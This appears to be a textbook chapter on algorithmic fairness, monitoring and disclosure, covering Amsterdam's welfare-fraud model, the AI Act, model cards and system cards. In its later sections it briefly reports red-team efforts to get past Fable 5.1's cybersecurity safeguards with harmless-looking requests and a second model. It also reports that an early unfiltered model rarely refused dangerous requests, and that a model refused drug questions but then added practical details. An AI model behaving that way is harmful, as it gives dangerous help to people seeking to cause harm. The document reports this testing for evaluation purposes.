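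The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose curves people can read, and gave it 15 inputs, such as applicants' assets and any previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists' published methodology, gives these figures for the first version:

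| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city had decided to judge fairness by the second row, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model was about 30% worse for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers' errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

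The city's measure can miss a difference in how the model treats Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. According to the figures in the table, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all the applicants in each group, it would have met the city's criterion, but it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

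The team reweighted the training data in the same way as in the bird example. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished on the city's chosen measure, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

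Other gaps grew after the correction. Precision differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tested for, got worse. A more accurate model can reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

The city ran a live pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

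### Why the Amsterdam repair failed

The training data fairly clearly explain the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose that 7% was also the true share who deserved it, and that the model's scores were accurate for a population where half did. In that population, an applicant at the model's threshold of 0.56 would have odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 of deserving investigation. In the real population, the odds would be 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

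The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had apparently tested the reweighted model on the same applications that had revealed the original bias, so the pilot was the first time it was tried on new people. The label may also have contributed, since the city admitted that staff could disagree about which applications deserved investigation.

Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would include zero. If the rates had been 30% and 36.6%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but the interval would exclude zero. Readers can't tell from the 22% figure alone whether chance could explain the gap, which is another reason to publish the counts, as Lighthouse Reports did.

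The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare the model's results only with caseworkers' earlier record. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a better comparison.

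### Two readings of the Amsterdam case

The Amsterdam case can be read as a failure of transparency. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city followed "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook", and the system was still biased and ineffective. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He considered the whole project "fundamentally a bad idea".

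The city's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better error rates would not have addressed.

The other interpretation is that transparency worked because it stopped a bad system early. Amsterdam measured its model's errors, compared them with caseworkers' errors, and ended the pilot after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years.

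The second reading fits the facts better, with two qualifications. First, the error rates by group were the main evidence of bias, and neither published account suggests that the readable formula helped anyone find or repair it. Second, stopping the model did not make the treatment of applicants fair, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

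The city's public record is also out of date. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry still claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results.

### Monitoring after release

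A repair that works this year can fail next year, when different people apply or another developer changes the pipeline. The lender should track several things, which become available at different times:

- Every day: the share of blank or unusual values in each input, and any change to the model, pipeline or threshold.
- Every month: the share of applicants flagged, overall and by group, and how often loan officers overrule the model.
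- Once outcomes are known: recall, false positive rate and calibration for each group.
- Whenever they arrive: complaints, and the results of investigating them.

The lender also has to decide in advance how large a change should trigger an investigation. After the repair, the model flags 11.3% of applicants. With about 1,670 applicants a month, the monthly figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. If the lender investigates whenever the figure is more than two standard errors from 11.3%, it will get a false alarm about every two years. If it waits for a difference of more than three standard errors, which means a figure outside the range of about 9.0% to 13.6%, it will get a false alarm about every 30 years but miss more small changes.

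If someone accidentally restored the old treatment of blanks, the overall share would rise to 12.9%, which is still within that range, but the share in group B would rise from 10.4% to 18.5%. Group B's normal range is wider, about 5% to 15%, because only about 330 of its members apply each month, but the increase would very probably show up in the first month. A lender without continuing access to ethnicity data can monitor applicants with blank histories instead, since the fault would affect them most.

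TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) describes a voluntary Dutch guideline for public bodies. The guideline also covers simple rule-based systems that fall outside the AI Act. As a minimum check, if 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar proportion of the people the algorithm selects should have one. The organisation must justify any significant difference or revise its approach.

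This check is useful because it doesn't require outcomes, but it can miss a serious fault. Group B makes up 20% of the lender's applicants, and it made up 29% of those flagged before the repair and 18% afterwards. The check would have revealed the original problem, but the repaired model would have passed even though it still misses 50% of the defaulters in group B, compared with 30% in group A.

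An alarm helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. The lender could decide in advance that an unexplained change leads to an investigation within a week, that loan officers take over the affected applications in the meantime, and that a named manager can switch the model off. Amsterdam's team judged its pilot by whether the model was fair and whether it did better than caseworkers. When the results were bad, some of the team wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official in charge still had the authority to refuse.

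### Corrective duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must have a monitoring plan as part of their technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Credit-scoring companies will therefore have three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

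The Dublin company can't monitor much by itself because the Vienna bank has the repayment records. Article 72 provides for data from deployers or other sources, but the company would be wise to specify in its contract which figures the bank will send and how often.

*Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform distributors and deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes.

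This duty requires fast action, but whether it applies depends on what counts as breaking the rules. The false zeros would probably count, since the model's declared accuracy did not hold for people with blank histories. A recall of 50% for group B is less clearly a violation, because the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy. Article 20 also does not require the provider to inform people the system has already scored. The bank would learn about the false zeros, but the 70 applicants it refused would find out only if the bank told them or they asked for an explanation.

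## Publishing documentation and judging what others publish

The lender now has test results, logs, a comparison of groups and a partly tested repair, all in internal files. Before anyone else can use them, the lender has to decide what to publish, in what form and for whom. Researchers and governments have developed several standard documents for this purpose.

### The main documents

A datasheet explains why someone collected a dataset, what each record contains, how the records were gathered and cleaned, which uses suit them and who maintains them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing it from the sheets that come with electronic components. The Dublin company's datasheet would describe 400,000 loans made between 2019 and 2024 and mention that the developers had removed loans with blank credit histories. A careful bank could conclude that it should not let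 the model score applicants with blank histories. The datasheet should also warn that the data include only people who received a loan.

A model card is a short structured document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019. Their format includes separate results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups.

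A system card covers a model together with the instructions, filters and tools around it. Chatbot developers typically publish one with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that these additions can matter a great deal. When testers sent harmful requests through the developer interface without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help 5.3% of the time. The figure was 0.5% on Anthropic's own website, where hidden instructions accompany every conversation.

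Some governments also keep public registers of the algorithms they use. A good entry states what the algorithm is for, which office is responsible, what data it uses, what part staff play in the decision, how people can object, and how well the system performed in tests. It also needs a date and a current status. Entries easily go out of date, as Amsterdam's for Smart Check did. The team that wrote an entry has often moved on by the time the results arrive.

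### A model card for the loan model

Here is a card for the lender's model before the repair:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Loan-default model, version 3.1, threshold 20% |
| Purpose | To help loan officers decide on consumer loans by predicting who will fall 90 days behind within a year |
| Unsuitable uses | Business loans, fraud detection, setting interest rates |
| Training data | Past consumer loans, described in a separate datasheet |
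| Test | 10,000 people who applied between January and June 2025, none of them in the training data. The lender approved them all, and 1,000 defaulted. Its own staff ran the test once, in July 2026. |
| Overall results | Flagged 660 of 1,000 defaulters (66%, interval 63–69%) and 630 of 9,000 reliable borrowers (7%, interval 6.5–7.5%). Accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.0% for flagging nobody. |
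| Group A | Flagged 560 of 800 defaulters (70%, interval 67–73%) and 360 of 7,200 reliable borrowers (5%, interval 4.5–5.5%) |
| Group B | Flagged 100 of 200 defaulters (50%, interval 43–57%) and 270 of 1,800 reliable borrowers (15%, interval 13–17%) |
| Calibration | Understates high risks. Where it predicted 65% on average, 80% defaulted. |
| Known failure | Treats a blank credit history as no history. In group B, it wrongly flagged 180 of 300 reliable borrowers with blank histories. |
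| Current measures | Loan officers decide applications with blank histories by hand until a repaired version has passed a test on new applicants. |

The card fits on a page, and most of it follows from the accuracy statement the lender needed anyway. A lender would most like to leave out the rows on group B and the known failure, but those rows are the most useful to a loan officer, who can learn from them which flags to distrust.

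### Degrees of open release

A document can be wrong, so outsiders may want to check it against the system. How much they can check depends on what the provider releases:

| Release | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a website or developer interface | How often the model is right on the outsider's own test cases, and how its output changes with the input | Whether the provider has changed the model since last week, and how the model computes its output |
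| Weights | The same things on a copy that the provider can't change, plus the calculation inside the model | Where the training data came from |
| Weights and code | How the developers prepared the data and trained the model, if they release that part of the code | Whether the data contained errors or test questions |
| Weights, code and training data | Whether test questions were in the training data, and, at great expense, whether retraining gives a similar model | How well the model works in a particular company's hands |

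A model's accuracy in use depends partly on the people it scores and the threshold, so even the most open release doesn't reveal it. An outsider with the loan model's weights could test the model on other applicants, but would need the lender's records to find out how it performs on the lender's customers.

Weights also don't show where the training data came from, because many different datasets could produce similar weights. Someone with only the weights of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have seen how each input affected the score, but not that the score was a prediction of health care costs. Researchers can sometimes get a language model to repeat a passage of its training text, which is good evidence that the passage was in the data. If the model doesn't repeat it, the passage may still have been there.

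People with access to a model's training data can use tools such as OLMoTrace to search it for an answer's wording, and testers can check whether it contains their test questions. Companies rarely allow this. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of 13 major AI companies that described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside parties such as auditors access to it.

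### How complete published documents are

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often, so readers were more likely to learn how a model was made than how often it was wrong. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that the cards helped anyone choose a better model.

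Regulation has not solved the problem for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of devices it has authorised. A 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 items, such as the data behind the device and its accuracy, and the average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and nearly half reported no clinical study. Summaries published after the agency issued guidelines in 2021 scored only about 0.9 points higher. Companies may have given the regulator the missing information in confidence, but a doctor choosing between two devices can't see it.

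The most detailed comparison of the companies behind chatbots is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators about how companies build, test and distribute their main models. They contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, partly using an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

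IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much the overlap inflated the results.

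The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the result is good. In some cases, a company can earn the point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. All 100 indicators count equally, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as much as disclosing a measure of test contamination. Only four indicators concern tests of capabilities, and those are more useful than the total to a user who wants to know how often a chatbot is wrong.

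The results also show that openness and transparency are only loosely connected. From the published scores, the five companies that release their models' weights average 50 points and the other eight about 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM, without which the remaining four average 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights and scored 32, 31 and 26, while Writer, which does not release its weights, came second.

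### Why the average score fell

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 score is given as 40 in Wan and colleagues' summary and as 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's headline calls the fall a decline in transparency, but much of it has other causes.

The simplest reason for the 17-point fall in the average score is that the index scored different companies in 2025. Four were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of only 6 points, so the change of companies accounts for about 11 of the 17 points.

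The remaining 6 points may partly reflect harder indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", while the new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the developers specifically trained for. A fair comparison would score the same companies on the same indicators, but nine indicators are too few for a reliable comparison.

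All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, and many used them to publish new information. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral didn't write their own reports, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop of any company.

Some companies did become less open about particular things. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not for its 2025 model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. These cases are better evidence of a decline in openness than the average score. A 2026 edition could give a clearer comparison if it keeps the new indicators, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

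### Reading a system card

A reader can judge a system card by asking six questions. Here they are applied to Anthropic's card of September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it identify the version? | Yes. Tests used the final model unless stated otherwise, though those on the website used a near-final version of the hidden instructions. |
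| Does it define its metrics? | Yes, for the main safety tests. The "harmless response rate", for example, is the share of harmful prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm. |
| Does it describe the test conditions? | Mostly. It gives the languages, the interface and which safeguards were switched off. |
| Does it state the uncertainty? | For some results, such as 94.67% ± 0.73 points |
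| Does it give results by group? | Partly. It includes a bias benchmark and tests in several languages, but the main table on harmful requests combines seven languages. |
| Does it report known failures? | Yes, with examples |

The margins of error help readers judge whether a difference between models is due to chance. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate through the developer interface was 1.7 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. This gap is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, differed by 0.01 points on the website, well within the margin.

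Anthropic is also fairly candid about what got worse. Most of the 1.7-point gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model refused the explicit request but then added related practical details. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

The card is much less informative about training data. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. That description is too general to show whether the data covered Austrian mortgage law or included a particular benchmark. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about Fable 5, listed the model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

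Anthropic's own staff also ran most of the tests, and even when a result is precise, readers may not be able to tell what follows from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point about the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the second threshold for biological risk, but complains that readers can't tell what score would have crossed it. If a company chooses the threshold after seeing the result, readers can't use the published score to hold the company to anything.

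Readers should also check that they have the right document. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card. Published cards change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, begins with a list of corrections made two days later, including to figures labelled with the wrong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. Without one, two people could correctly quote different numbers from the same card.

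### Objections to disclosure

Companies often object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold a training method, which a competitor could copy, but not an error rate, which doesn't show anyone how to build the model. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. They cite IBM, which earned every point on data, computing power and other inputs, as evidence that companies can disclose far more if they choose. IBM's example is less persuasive for a company whose main advantage is its training method, since IBM may have had less to lose.

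Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing data. Nobody should publish 400,000 people's loan records so that outsiders can check a model. Even summary figures can expose people. If they show four defaulters in a group of 40 applicants, a neighbour who knows three of the defaulters might work out the fourth. The lender can publish a datasheet instead of the data, combine very small groups in its summary figures, and let an auditor examine the full figures under a duty of confidentiality.

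Disclosure can also help attackers. A full description of a chatbot's filters would show people which requests get through. But companies can usually describe a safeguard without explaining how to defeat it. Eight of the 13 companies in the index earned the point for disclosing how they protect their model weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

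People who know how a model works may also game it. If applicants learn that high card balances count against them, some will pay off their cards, which probably makes them better borrowers. But suppose the model also favours applicants who fill in an optional field. Once this became known, everyone would fill it in, and filling it in would no longer predict anything. This is a reason to keep some inputs or weights secret, but not to withhold error rates, which applicants can't exploit.

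In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) raise a different problem, which is that providers control what their own explanations show. They distinguish disclosure, in which people see the original documents, from communication, in which the provider describes something that stays hidden. In their view, the debate about AI has replaced disclosure with explanation, and no outsider checks whether the explanations are accurate. Once an explanation counts as transparency, the provider need not open the system, and secrecy comes to seem acceptable. They were writing about the draft AI Act, but the concern applies equally to model cards and system cards, which providers write about their own models and systems.

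Anthropic's September card illustrates the problem. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted use and that the other ten relied on harmless-looking requests that its policy allows. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to complete the attack. Anthropic may well be right that these findings matter little, but readers get both the findings and that judgement from the company whose model was tested.

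Disclosing original documents doesn't fully solve this, because the provider also chooses which documents to release, as X did with its code. Original documents can also be unusable, as the model's weights would be for most loan applicants. Busuioc and colleagues themselves regard disclosure as necessary but not sufficient. People need explanations they can understand, and someone other than the provider needs enough access to check them.

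### Outside audits and graded access

Different people can have different degrees of access, which answers many of these objections. For the loan model, a reasonable division would be:

- The public gets the model card, the change log and a way to report errors.
- Banks that use the model also get the datasheet and the right to test the model on their own past applicants before buying it.
- Approved auditors and researchers can run the model freely, examine the training data in a secure place and compare groups.
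- Regulators and courts can obtain everything, including the logs of disputed cases.

AI companies already do something similar before major releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, several versions of the model three weeks before release. One had the outer filters switched off, and another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards. In SecureBio's tests, an early version without the outer filters rarely refused one kind of dangerous request, and OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request.

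An ordinary user could not have found this fault, because the versions with all their safeguards refused every time. The testers needed access that would be dangerous to give everyone. SecureBio also published its own account, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's. The main weakness is the retest. OpenAI had learned which requests the early version failed to refuse, so a perfect score on the same test doesn't show how the model handles other requests, just as the lender can't show that its repair works by testing it on the original applicants.

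An audit may be little more independent than a model card if the provider picks the auditor, pays for the work, chooses the test cases and can veto publication. The auditor should at least choose the tests and be free to publish the main findings, with a short delay if a fault is dangerous. A public body could fund the audit through a fee on providers. Researchers who test a product without an invitation also need assurance that the provider won't sue them for good-faith work.

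The Michigan sepsis researchers, ProPublica, and Buolamwini and Gebru did the best-known outside audits without the models' weights or code. They had the systems' outputs, the true outcomes, and test cases that the providers had not chosen. For scoring systems, a right to obtain these three things would probably expose more faults than releasing the weights would. Finding the cause of a fault usually takes more information, such as which label the developers chose.
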